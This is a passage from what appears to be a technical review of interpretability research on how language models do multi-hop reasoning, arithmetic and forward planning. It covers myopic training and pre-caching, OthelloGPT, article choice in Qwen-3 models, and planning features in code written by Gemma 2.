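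Two-hop sentences that named the friend did not help on their own. Only sentences that left out the name required the model to work out who the friend was, as the test questions did. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people instead of a reusable way to combine facts. But people without two-hop sentences had friends and enemies only among themselves, so both hops were always new. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the model might have succeeded if just the first person had been new.

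### Longer chains of facts

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the task to questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of Jennifer?" They trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on sample questions and on facts about 500 people, each with 20 relations. The table shows how many sample questions the model needed in training to score above 80 per cent on new ones.

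| Hops | Training questions | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The number of training questions rises tenfold with each hop, but their share of all possible questions falls by half. The model has seen only an eighth of the four-hop questions and answers almost all the rest, so it is not just memorising answers. It needs more training questions because there are more ways to combine relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two places of a four-hop question, the model again needed only 20,000 examples, even though every answer still required four facts.

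Probes on the four-hop model could identify all the intermediate people from the last position of the prompt. Yao and colleagues then patched in activations from questions with a different person at one of the hops. Changing the person at the first hop had its strongest effect in the first layer, changing the person at the second had most of its effect in layers 2 and 3, and later hops depended on later layers. The model works through the chain in order, much as the tree model moves up from the goal one level at a time.

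They also prove a lower bound on the number of layers this takes. For a transformer with L layers, H heads per layer, width d and p bits of numerical precision,

L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where k is the number of hops. The proof assumes that where the heads attend does not depend on the person in the question, and it holds for the hardest sets of relations. The required depth thus grows in proportion to k, but the constant is tiny. With the 12 heads and width of 768 of the smallest GPT-2, and 16-bit numbers, the bound demands a second layer only for chains of more than about 1.2 million hops. The evidence that a four-hop question occupies several layers comes from the patching, not the theorem.

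A model that learned two-hop questions first, and then three-hop ones, needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Its circuit grew in stages, adding lookups for later hops to those it already had. Mixing all three kinds of question from the start helped only a little. The order of training seems to matter more here than for the graph-search models, which benefited from easy examples even when these were mixed with hard ones.

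### A sum made of rules of thumb

All these circuits pass an intermediate result from one step to the next. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that pretrained models instead do arithmetic with a large collection of simple rules. They studied four models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, on sums with two numbers. Llama 3 8B represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the whole answer at once rather than digit by digit.

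Patching showed that, in a problem such as 226 − 68, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position. From about the middle of the network onwards, the feed-forward layers at that position produce the answer, 158. Only about 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 per cent, are needed to get most arithmetic problems right.

One of these neurons, in layer 24, is strongly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. It could not single out 158 on its own. But suppose a second neuron favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results between 140 and 160. Only 158 gets a boost from all three. In the real model, many such neurons each add a little to the logit of the correct answer. Some respond to just one of the two operands, for instance when the first is even, and often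 pass information to later layers instead of promoting an answer.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. They sorted 91 per cent of the important neurons into types of rule by comparing the sums that activated each neuron with the sums each rule covered. Disabling all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy more on the sums that the rule covered than on others. Accuracy on the covered sums fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. It did not fall to zero because the remaining rules still favoured the right answer.

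Sums the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than sums it got right, but those neurons added less to the correct answer, so its mistakes do not come from a shortage of rules. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published versions from throughout its training, the rules emerged gradually. They already accounted for most of Pythia's arithmetic in the earliest version that was good at arithmetic, so they did not replace an earlier method.

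Whether this is reasoning depends partly on what it is compared with. Unlike memorisation of individual sums, it uses rules that each cover many sums, and the model combines them differently for each sum. But most of the rules that promote an answer could work in parallel, whereas in the proof and recall circuits one step needs the result of another. A bag of heuristics can therefore generalize to new sums without the sequence of dependent steps that distinguishes multi-step reasoning.

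### Adding months

The rules may be better organised than they seem when examined individually. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Disabling them lowered accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent, while disabling all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86 per cent, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers.

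The 28 neurons form groups, each of which represents the sum as a point on a circle. For a sum a + b and a circle with period T, the coordinates of the point are

cos(2π(a + b)/T) and sin(2π(a + b)/T).

The circle with period 10 works like a ten-position dial that shows the last digit of the sum. For 18 + 4, it points to 2, which fits 12, 22 and 32 equally well. The circle with period 2 shows that the sum is even, and those with periods of 20, 50 and 100 help determine its size. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the two neurons for odd and even sums, some of the probability moved to neighbouring numbers.

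A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 2 would look like an isolated heuristic if examined alone, although it belongs to a systematic way of representing numbers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses this point to argue that a circuit containing such neurons can amount to understanding, because its parallel computations are ambiguous individually but determine the answer together. Some of the addition heuristics in later layers might be reading out a sum that earlier neurons have computed. Neither arithmetic study tested this, and the two analysed different versions of Llama.

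The 28 neurons also work on questions that are not written as sums. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around a circle of 12 months. Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by copying part of the activation from one prompt into another. After they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying it from the August question into an unrelated sum tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. The same neurons also add weekdays and hours. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that language models use a compact core of arithmetic neurons for symbols, computer code and word problems.

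The 14 has the same role as Texas in the question about Dallas. It appears in neither the question nor the answer, and replacing it changes the answer in a predictable way. By that standard, adding months is two-step reasoning, even if many small rules working in parallel do the addition itself. In both tasks, the model can also complete the first step and fail at the second. Llama 3.1 8B gives a wrong answer for twenty months after October. But when Feucht and colleagues transplanted activations from month questions that the model had got wrong into ordinary sums, the model gave the correct total, such as 30, in 63 per cent of cases. It had therefore often completed the first step before getting the month wrong.

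## Training GPT-2 and Pythia without an incentive to prepare for later tokens

Researchers designed the tree, graph and logic puzzles so that a model would have to work something out before writing the answer. Ordinary text may not require this. A language model might prepare for later words because training rewarded preparation, or it might compute only what it needs for the next word, and some of the results might happen to be useful again later. One way to distinguish these explanations is to remove the reward for preparation and measure how much worse the model performs.

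### Later words in a single hidden state

The question arose partly because researchers can often read later words from a model's activations before the model produces them. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". They took the residual stream vector at "in", inserted it at the end of an unrelated prompt, and checked whether the model still predicted "New" and then "York". The most successful prompts consisted of ten vectors, instead of words, that they had trained to bring out what the inserted vector revealed about later tokens.

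This method worked best on the middle layers, where it recovered the token after the next one in about 48 per cent of cases. A baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs recovered it in 20.1 per cent. The immediate next token, by contrast, is easiest to read from the last layer. Accuracy ranged from 26 per cent when the model's confidence in its next token was below 30 per cent to 95 per cent when it was above 90 per cent. The method was no more accurate on names that span several tokens, such as "New York City", than on other text.

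These figures are somewhat inflated. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Their method also supplied the tokens in between, so the model already had "New" in its input when it had to produce "York". Linear maps that used the vector alone did much worse, though still better than the baseline.

Other probing studies also find that the information fades quickly. Ma and Rui found that, on general text, their probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. For models writing out a chain of thought, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that a probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two steps, but that models showed longer foresight only on tasks whose written solutions follow a regular pattern.

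None of this shows why the information is there. *Before the Choice* (2026) argues that a decodable continuation could come from a computation about the future, from knowledge of how things in the text are related, or from a decoder that has learned to reconstruct the continuation.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues compare two explanations. One is pre-caching, which training rewards only through the losses at later positions. The other, which they call breadcrumbs, is that the features that best predict the next token also happen to help predict later ones. For example, to predict "New" after "Madison Square Garden is located in", a model may need a representation of New York City. That representation would also help it predict "York", even if training had never rewarded it for preparing for later tokens.

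To separate the two, they developed myopic training. The model can still attend to earlier positions and learn which information to use from them, but the loss at a later position can't change what the network computes at earlier ones. In the sum of gradients described at the start of the report, myopic training keeps the terms for how a position's computation affects its own prediction and drops the terms for how it affects later ones.

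More formally, let ℓᵢ be the loss at position i, written as a function of the parameters used at each position up to i. Parameters θ̃ are myopic if setting θ = θ̃ minimises

Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ),

where only the last argument, the parameters at position i itself, may vary. With the earlier computation held fixed, no other parameters would give better next-token predictions. The myopia gap is the lowest loss that a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss that any model of the same design can reach. If breadcrumbs are enough, the gap is small.

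Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training finds such parameters under certain conditions, including that the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl). A real transformer's loss isn't convex, so they estimate the gap by training one model myopically and another normally, then comparing the results.

### Ten sines prepared in advance

They first tried the method on a task where preparation should clearly help. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It has to output

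yₙ = xₙ if zₙ = 0,

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if zₙ = 1.

If the sum had only two terms and the last two numbers were 0.3 and 0.1, the answer with the switch on would be sin(3) + sin(1), or about 0.98. The current answer never includes the sine of the current number, but any of the next ten answers may include it.

A two-layer transformer can solve this by computing one sine at each position in the first layer and adding the previous ten in the second. Without preparation, it would have to fetch ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines at once, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

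The table shows the loss of models trained each way. The loss is divided by p because the sum is needed at only a fraction p of positions. A model that always output zero would score 1.26.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The normal models learned the task, while the myopic ones did barely better than always answering zero. Linear probes found the sine of the current number after the first layer of the normal models, and the sines of the previous ten numbers after the second. The probes could not have computed the sines, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear correlation. Even when p was 0.01, which meant that about 90 per cent of the sines would never be needed, the model computed them in advance.

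Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. The normal model correctly multiplied four-digit numbers by eight-digit numbers 99 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the myopic model.

In another experiment, they padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros. Longer padding helped the normal model, which suggests that it used the positions of the zeros for intermediate work, much as the tree model used its register tokens. The myopic model had no incentive to do this, since the next token was another zero. Its accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers fell from 39 to 5 per cent when the padded length rose from five digits to ten.

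### The myopia gap in ordinary text

For language, Wu and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset. They trained four versions:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, but reading earlier positions from the normal model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

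The myopia gap is 0.12, which means that the normal model assigned the correct token about 13 per cent more probability than the myopic model did, on a geometric average. Access to earlier positions made a far larger difference. The myopic model achieved 94 per cent of the normal model's improvement from this access, without any training to make earlier positions more useful for later predictions.

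The version that read from the normal model benefited from whatever that model had stored at earlier positions, but could devote all its own computation to the next token. If preparing for later tokens had greatly reduced the normal model's accuracy on the next token, this version should have been clearly better, but its loss was only 0.02 lower.

There were still signs of some pre-caching. When Wu and colleagues tested the models on excerpts from books, the myopic model did slightly better at the start of an excerpt, where there is little earlier computation to draw on, but soon fell behind. However, the training passages were only 64 tokens long, so training gave neither model an incentive to prepare for tokens further ahead than that.

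Wu and colleagues used eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, to see whether larger models prepare more. The gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. They conclude that larger models can plan for the future in a way that small ones cannot.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. All the Pythia runs started from pretrained checkpoints, because the 10 million short passages used were too few to train the larger models from scratch. Each model had therefore already learned to pre-cache under normal training, and the myopic runs measure the effect of removing the incentive to do so. The measured gap may be too small because some of the pre-caching survived, or too large because the change disrupted circuits for which a myopic model trained from scratch would have learned alternatives. The largest model also received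 about eight times as many updates as the smallest, at a lower learning rate. These settings were the same for normal and myopic training at each size, but they could still affect how the gap changes between sizes.

Wu and colleagues also measured the gradients at published checkpoints from Pythia-410M's training. The part of the gradient from the immediate prediction was consistently larger than the part from later predictions. Training therefore pushed mainly towards predicting the next token, although a smaller push in a consistent direction can still produce a circuit.

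### Three sources of training signal

A myopia gap measures the value of preparation for a whole model. It doesn't identify which features the model learned for later use. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace individual features back to the gradients that produced them. For a feature in the residual stream at one position and layer, they divide the total gradient into three parts:

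- the direct part comes from the prediction of the next token and passes through the residual stream vector at that position and layer
- the pre-cached part comes from later predictions and reaches the same vector through attention
- the shared part doesn't pass through that vector at all.

The shared part matters because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature helps predict the next token at position 30, training strengthens the weights that compute it, and those weights may also compute it at position 10, where it has no immediate use. So a feature that does not help predict the next token is not necessarily pre-cached.

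Rofin and colleagues calculate the parts by blocking the gradient at the chosen vector and comparing the result with the unblocked gradient. The gradient that blocking removes from the immediate loss is the direct part, the gradient it removes from later losses is the pre-cached part, and the rest is shared. The three parts always add up to the full gradient.

They then measure how much each part contributed to a feature. After training a model, they fit a linear probe for the feature and retrain the model from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. At each update they calculate how much each part of the gradient reduces

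½(w·r − w·r*)²,

where w is the probe's direction, r the vector in the model being trained and r* the vector in the finished model. Adding this up over training gives each part's influence on the feature.

### Copying needs preparation

In one of their test tasks, the model receives ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three and has to output the token that most often followed A. The natural solution resembles the copying circuit that Elhage and colleagues found and takes two attention layers. In the first, the model records at each position whether the previous token was A. In the second, it finds the positions that follow an A and counts how often each token appears there.

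The record is useless while the random tokens are still coming in, because nothing can help predict them. Two-layer models got the first output token right 99 per cent of the time with normal training and 76 per cent with myopic training. The normally trained models needed pre-caching but not weight sharing. They did no worse when the first ten positions had their own weights and so could not simply inherit the feature from later positions.

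In ordinary text, unlike in this task, the previous token usually helps predict the next one. A myopic language model could therefore learn to record the previous token to help with its immediate prediction, and a later layer could use that record for copying. Breadcrumbs of this kind might explain why myopic GPT-2 lost so little performance, though nobody has examined its circuits to check.

### The board inside OthelloGPT

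In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a move can flip the opponent's discs. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, only on lists of moves and found a representation of the board in its activations. *Before the Choice* notes that representing the current board is different from representing the positions that possible moves would lead to, so this representation is not a plan. But it raises the question of why next-token training would lead a model to represent more than it needs to predict the next move.

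Some discs don't affect which moves are currently legal, though they may matter a few moves later. A model that only has to predict a legal next move could ignore them. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer OthelloGPT on random legal games. Probes read the squares holding these discs less accurately than squares that affect the next move, and the difference grew in deeper layers. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the influence of each part of the gradient.

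| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, while the influences from preparation and shared weights are positive. This explains why the model represents these squares, but less well than the others. Most of the influence seems to come from shared weights rather than preparation. The model uses the same weights in every position, and a square that is irrelevant in one position is relevant in many others.

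The intervals come from a single training run and only the 16 central squares, and the results varied considerably over the course of a game. However, pre-caching seems to matter for this model. A myopic OthelloGPT trained less stably, never performed as well, and had a much weaker representation of the board.

### Why the story models lost so much more

Rofin and colleagues also trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is more than six times the gap in GPT-2. It means that the normal models gave the correct token about twice the probability that the myopic models did, on a geometric average.

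The setups differ in several ways:

| | GPT-2 | Story models |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 128 |
| Training passages | 4.6 million, each used once | 256,000, each used about four times |
| Updates | about 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Length of passages | 64 tokens | up to 64 tokens |
| Normal loss | 3.28 | 2.53 |
| Myopic loss | 3.40 | 3.29 |

The two teams may also have blocked gradients differently. When a head attends to an earlier position, it uses one set of weights to compute the key, which helps determine how much it attends there, and another to compute the value it copies. Wu and colleagues let both sets learn from the later loss and block the gradient only from going further back. Rofin and colleagues present their method as the same, but describe blocking the gradient after the keys and values have been computed. If they did exactly that, these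 weights could learn only from a token's attention to itself. The models would then have trouble learning what to look up in earlier text, and their loss would rise for a reason that has little to do with preparing for later tokens.

Training time is another possible reason. The myopic story models fell behind very early, and 1,000 updates may not have been enough for them to learn other ways of using the earlier text. Model size could also matter, but it is unclear whether being smaller should widen or narrow the gap. The Pythia results suggest that smaller models should have smaller gaps, but a model with four narrow layers has less capacity to compute at the last moment what it did not compute earlier, like the two-layer model that could not compute ten sines at once.

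Preparing for later tokens may also help more on children's stories than on other text. The stories repeat names and phrases, so copying is useful, and because their sentences are simple, more of the remaining difficulty may lie in keeping track of earlier events. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the two gaps don't show how pre-caching depends on size. There is also no version of the story models without access to earlier positions, so the gap of 0.76 can't be compared with the total value of context.

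The probes suggest that the myopic story models represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the normal models did, and the direct gradient accounted for most of the learning of these features. The exception was a token's position in the complete story, which a model had to infer from the text because the excerpts began at random points. In the two middle layers of the normal models, pre-caching influenced this feature more than the direct gradient did. Rofin and colleagues conclude that syntax doesn't need pre-caching but coherent text does, although their evidence about coherence is the myopic models' higher loss, which doesn't measure coherence directly.

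### Delayed effects in Gemma 2 2B

Tracing gradients through training requires training the model twice, which is too expensive for large models. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues therefore used a substitute that needs only the finished model. They took features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 15, set each one to zero at the token where it was most active, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For each feature they calculated

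Q = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the next prediction).

A high Q means that the feature acts mainly on later tokens. Under simplifying assumptions, such as a model that fits its data perfectly, Q also approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence near the end of training. It doesn't show how the feature first developed.

Of the 14,565 features with a noticeable effect, those with the most extreme Q values were mostly related to code or the formal structure of text. A feature for programming terms associated with class and method definitions had the highest Q, about 13,700, and a feature for HTML and CSS code had the lowest, 0.002. Code therefore seems to involve both very delayed and very immediate features. Adding high-Q features to the activations while the model wrote freely made it produce more code and punctuation.

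Rofin and colleagues then tested whether these delayed features make later tokens decodable. They trained linear maps, similar to those of Pal and colleagues, to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, and measured how closely each feature's direction matched the directions the maps used most. If pre-caching explained the decodability, features with high Q should have matched best. Instead, Q correlated negatively with the closeness of the match at every distance, so pre-cached features contributed less to predicting later tokens than direct ones did.

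They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, but it is better evidence of what such maps detect than of how much the model prepares. In the copying task, recording that the previous token was A is essential preparation, but that record doesn't identify any later token, so it would be of little use to a map trained to predict later tokens. A model could therefore rely heavily on pre-caching that these maps never detect.

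### Pre-caching without a plan, and a plan without pre-caching

Planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense requires a representation of a particular later word or concept that causes the model to produce it. The copying circuit also shows that pre-caching can happen without such a representation. In the sequence A B C A B, the model stores at the position of C the fact that B came before it, whether or not B ever appears again. Nothing at that position represents a word that the model is going to write. Similarly, the model computes every sine whether or not it is needed later.

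The reverse is also possible, because some planning helps with the next token, as when a model anticipates a noun to choose between "a" and "an". In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied this choice in three open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They adapted the linear maps of Pal and colleagues to read the word after the article from the position where the model chooses the article. In the best layers, the correct word was among the top five guesses about 90 per cent of the time, far more often than for randomly chosen tokens.

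Kim and Lee also found a direction that separates words starting with a vowel sound from those starting with a consonant sound, and used the map to translate it back to the earlier position. Changing the activations along the translated direction switched the article in 84 to 90 per cent of cases at the best layers. They infer that the models forecast the word and use its sound to choose the article. Because they measured the effect on the article and did not trace the circuit, the change may have acted on that choice directly instead of through the forecast.

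If their interpretation is right, the loss on the article alone is enough to reward forecasting the noun. Myopic training would leave that incentive in place, and the forecast could then serve as a breadcrumb that helps predict the noun. The same applies to backward planning in general, since a representation that shapes the words leading up to a target also helps predict those words. GPT-2's small myopia gap is therefore compatible with backward planning. Myopic training does discourage plans that don't affect the text until the planned word is due, and it discourages storing in advance any intermediate results that a model needs to form a plan at all.

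## Planning a few tokens ahead in grammar and code

One of the simplest tests of backward planning is whether a model chooses "a" or "an" to suit the noun that follows, a plan that reaches only two tokens ahead. Hanna and Ameisen looked for such plans in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

### Articles and verbs

The first task has 458 short descriptions of professions and objects. Each prompt gives one solved example and then a description such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". Only 105 of the descriptions need "an", and "a" is far more common in English, so a model that ignores the upcoming noun does best by always writing "a".

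In the second task, the model has to subtract. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the correct continuation is "is 1", while any larger remainder needs "are". The table shows how often the models chose the rarer word when it was correct. For the prompts that call for "an", the last column counts the features that represent the intended noun.

| Parameters | "an" | "is" | Features for the noun |
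|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | never | mostly wrong | very few |
| 4B | sometimes | just below chance | many when right, fewer when wrong |
| 8B | more often | always | many when right, fewer when wrong |
| 14B | over 80% | always | many in both cases |

All five models chose "a" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, and "are" was no problem for any of them.

The small models have trouble with "is" even though they can do the arithmetic. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb, every model wrote the correct number after the correct verb, and the small models almost always did so after the wrong one, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction by the time the number was due, but did not use the result to choose the verb one token earlier. The 14B model was much less accurate after a wrong verb. Given "is", it tended to write 1 whatever the remainder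 was, so it seems more sensitive to agreement both when choosing the verb and when choosing the number.

The article task is harder to score because many descriptions fit more than one noun. A bookkeeper also handles financial records, so a model that writes "a" may have chosen a different noun and matched the article to it. This could explain some of the 4B and 8B models' errors, but it is unlikely to explain why the smallest models never wrote "an". The subtraction task avoids this problem because only one number is correct.

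### The accountant circuit

To see how the 14B model arrives at "an", Hanna and Ameisen traced a circuit of transcoder features for each prompt. In the accountant example, it works roughly as follows:

1. At the last word of the prompt, "is", features for accounting and accountants become active.
2. These activate features that raise the logits of "accountant" or of its first letters, "acc".
3. Those in turn activate features that raise the logit of "an".
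4. The model writes "an", and on the next forward pass it can write "accountant".

The features in the first step seem to represent accountants wherever the subject comes up, so they are not specific to planning. They are part of a plan here because they influence which article the model chooses.

For the causal tests, Hanna and Ameisen selected these planning features automatically. A feature qualified if it was active at "is" and either raised the logit of the intended noun (or the start of it) or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. On prompts that a model had answered correctly, they set the features to zero, which lowered the probability of the correct article. On prompts that it had answered wrongly, they multiplied the features by five, which sharply raised that probability.

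Both effects appeared almost only where "an" was correct. This makes sense if the model writes "a" by default and needs information about the noun only to write "an" instead. The circuits show the same asymmetry. When a model correctly wrote "an", the planning features carried a larger share of the influence on its output than when it failed to. For "a", the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. The share was never large, and most of the influence probably runs through features that promote both articles.

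As a control, Hanna and Ameisen changed the same number of randomly chosen features active at the same position. Setting these to zero occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them by five did not help. The improvement from multiplying the planning features is therefore more specific evidence that they matter than the harm from setting them to zero.

The researchers also tested whether the planning features affect the output directly. The direction for accountants might happen to resemble the one that raises the logit of "an". Combined with a mechanism that favours both articles, this would be enough to produce the right article without an intermediate step that selects "an". The researchers repeated the interventions while holding all other features at their original values, which left only the direct effect on the output. The effects became much weaker. Zeroing did less harm, and boosting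 lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. The planning features must therefore work largely through later features, such as those that favour "an".

These experiments tested the backward half of the definition by measuring the article. Evidence for the forward half comes from steering. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while the models continued simple children's stories, the models often wrote the corresponding noun but seldom wrote "a" or "an" before it. The researchers take this as further evidence that the features do not directly raise the probability of the articles. It also suggests that the backward step works only where the text already calls for an article.

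### Partly formed circuits

In the 4B and 8B models, boosting the planning features raised the probability of "an" almost as much as in the 14B model. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models have an early version of the same mechanism. The connection from noun to article exists, but the noun's features are often too weak or absent, as the table shows.

The 8B model may have been planning a different noun, which would complicate this account. If it was about to write "a bookkeeper", it would have few active features for accountants, and multiplying these by five might replace a working plan with a new one. The experiment would still show that the link from "accountant" to "an" exists, but not that the original error came from a failure to plan. The subtraction task supports the account more clearly. In that task, boosting the features for the correct number also made "is" more likely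 on prompts that the smaller models had got wrong.

Other work finds similar behaviour in models as small as the Qwen-3 models that failed here. Kim and Lee switched the article by changing the forecast sound of the next word in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering towards a different answer noun also shifted the article in all 23 models tested, the smallest with 1 billion parameters. These results are compatible with Qwen-3's failures. Kim and Lee kept only Wikipedia passages where the model already predicted both the article and the next word correctly, so their results show that small models can use a forecast, but not how often they do. The models also come from different families. It is therefore safer to say that this kind of planning becomes more reliable with size than that it first appears at a particular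 number of parameters.

The main Qwen-3 experiments used models further trained to follow instructions, so they could not show whether next-token prediction alone would have been enough. Hanna and Ameisen therefore also tested the base models, without this training. From 1.7B parameters up, the base models chose "an" correctly slightly more often than the tuned ones, but no base model learned to choose "is" reliably on the subtraction task. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the article task resembles ordinary training text, while instruction tuning puts more weight on mathematics. The base models' results show that next-token training can teach a model to match an article to an upcoming noun, although the researchers traced the circuits only in the tuned models.

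### Is "an accountant" just one stored phrase?

A sceptic could say that the model treats "an accountant" as a single word split into two tokens. Writing "an" would then involve no more planning than writing the first half of a name.

Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where a stored phrase is much less plausible. The model has to calculate the remainder before it can choose the verb. Their tests with the wrong article also count against the objection, since a model that had stored "accountant" only as part of "an accountant" should rarely write it after "a". When they swapped "a" and "an", the best models still wrote the intended noun in 30 to 40 per cent of cases, both for nouns that take "a" and for nouns that take "an".

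Kim and Lee provide more direct evidence. They invented tokens that no model had seen in training and gave each an embedding (the vector that represents a token at the input) with the same general statistics as real words' embeddings. They put one of these tokens into a Chinese sentence and asked the model to translate the sentence, starting with "I saw". When they moved the token's embedding along the direction that separates initial vowel sounds from initial consonant sounds and changed nothing else, the model's preferred article switched from "a" to "an" in most cases.

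The models cannot have memorised phrases containing a token that did not exist during training, so they must apply something like a general rule. But the invented token was already in the prompt, so this experiment tests how models choose the article, not whether they forecast a noun. Kim and Lee's evidence for forecasting comes from their other experiments, which they repeated on a 70-billion-parameter model and in French and Italian. When they changed the sound that the model forecast, the article switched in 86 per cent of cases in the large model, 75 per cent in French and 66 per cent in Italian.

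### Spanish and Chinese

A model that plans ahead in English may not do so in Spanish. Spanish nouns are masculine or feminine, and the article must match, as in "el pulpo" (the octopus). Hanna and Ameisen wrote prompts for 411 Spanish nouns, similar to the English ones. No model chose the feminine "la" more than 60 per cent of the time when it was needed, and the models sometimes got even the masculine "el" wrong.

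Changing the planning features had little effect, mainly because there were few to change. Those few tended to respond to the English word, and "octopus" has no grammatical gender that could help with the choice. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the Qwen-3 models are not good enough at Spanish.

They had more success with Chinese, in which the models are strong. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English does in "a loaf of bread". The measure word depends on the noun, so birds and paintings take different ones. In ten sentences, the researchers suppressed the features for the coming noun and boosted those for a noun from a different sentence. The smallest model switched to the other noun's measure word in 20 per cent of cases, and the largest in 52 per cent. When the researchers allowed only direct effects, the success rate was about half as high. Some Chinese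 measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so a noun's features may directly raise the measure word's logit.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have no general planning mechanism. The models seem to learn separate circuits for different tasks, depending on how common each task is and how much it matters for the loss. This would explain why even the 14B model seldom plans far ahead when it writes rhyming couplets.

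### Searching for plans in code

Code gives a model more room to plan, because a bracket or comma may depend on something much later in the line. For example, Rofin and colleagues' most delayed feature in Gemma 2 2B related to class and method definitions. Nainani and colleagues searched the instruction-tuned version of the same model for plans while it wrote short Python functions. The tasks came from Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a collection of tasks with tests that a correct program must pass. The researchers analysed the first 60 tasks that the model solved.

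The two criteria for planning are called future-token encoding and precursor influence. A feature meets the first if it promotes a later token, the target. It meets the second if subtracting it early changes the next token and the text leading up to the target, and removes the target. If the feature matters only immediately before the target, the label is improvisation.

Testing every feature would take too long. With 26 layers, 16,384 features per layer and 100 tokens, a single prompt has more than 40 million combinations of feature and position. The researchers therefore narrow the search in stages:

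1. Find a small set of features that preserves at least 60 per cent of the model's probability for the next token when all others are set to zero. This typically leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and position.
2. Keep those that encode a later token, and group features that share a layer, a position and a target. A group has about 50 members on average.
3. Subtract each group as a whole, at several strengths, and check for precursor influence.
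4. For groups that pass, work backwards through the text to find the earliest position where the subtraction still removes the target.
5. Test the remaining features immediately before the target, to identify improvisation.

### Three programs

In one task, the function has to sort a list of school subjects and marks by the marks. The model writes

`return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

where `x[1]` means the second item in each pair, since Python counts from zero. The "1" comes eight tokens after the comma. When the model is about to write the comma, a feature that encodes "1" is already active at the word "sorted". After Nainani and colleagues subtracted the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. The shorter program sorts by subject name and fails the tests. By their criteria, the model writes the comma because it is planning to write "1".

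In another task, the model must give the nth tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. The model uses the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Subtracting features for "2" before the opening bracket made it write the incorrect `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1` instead. The earliest of these features was active at the word "find", near the start of the prompt.

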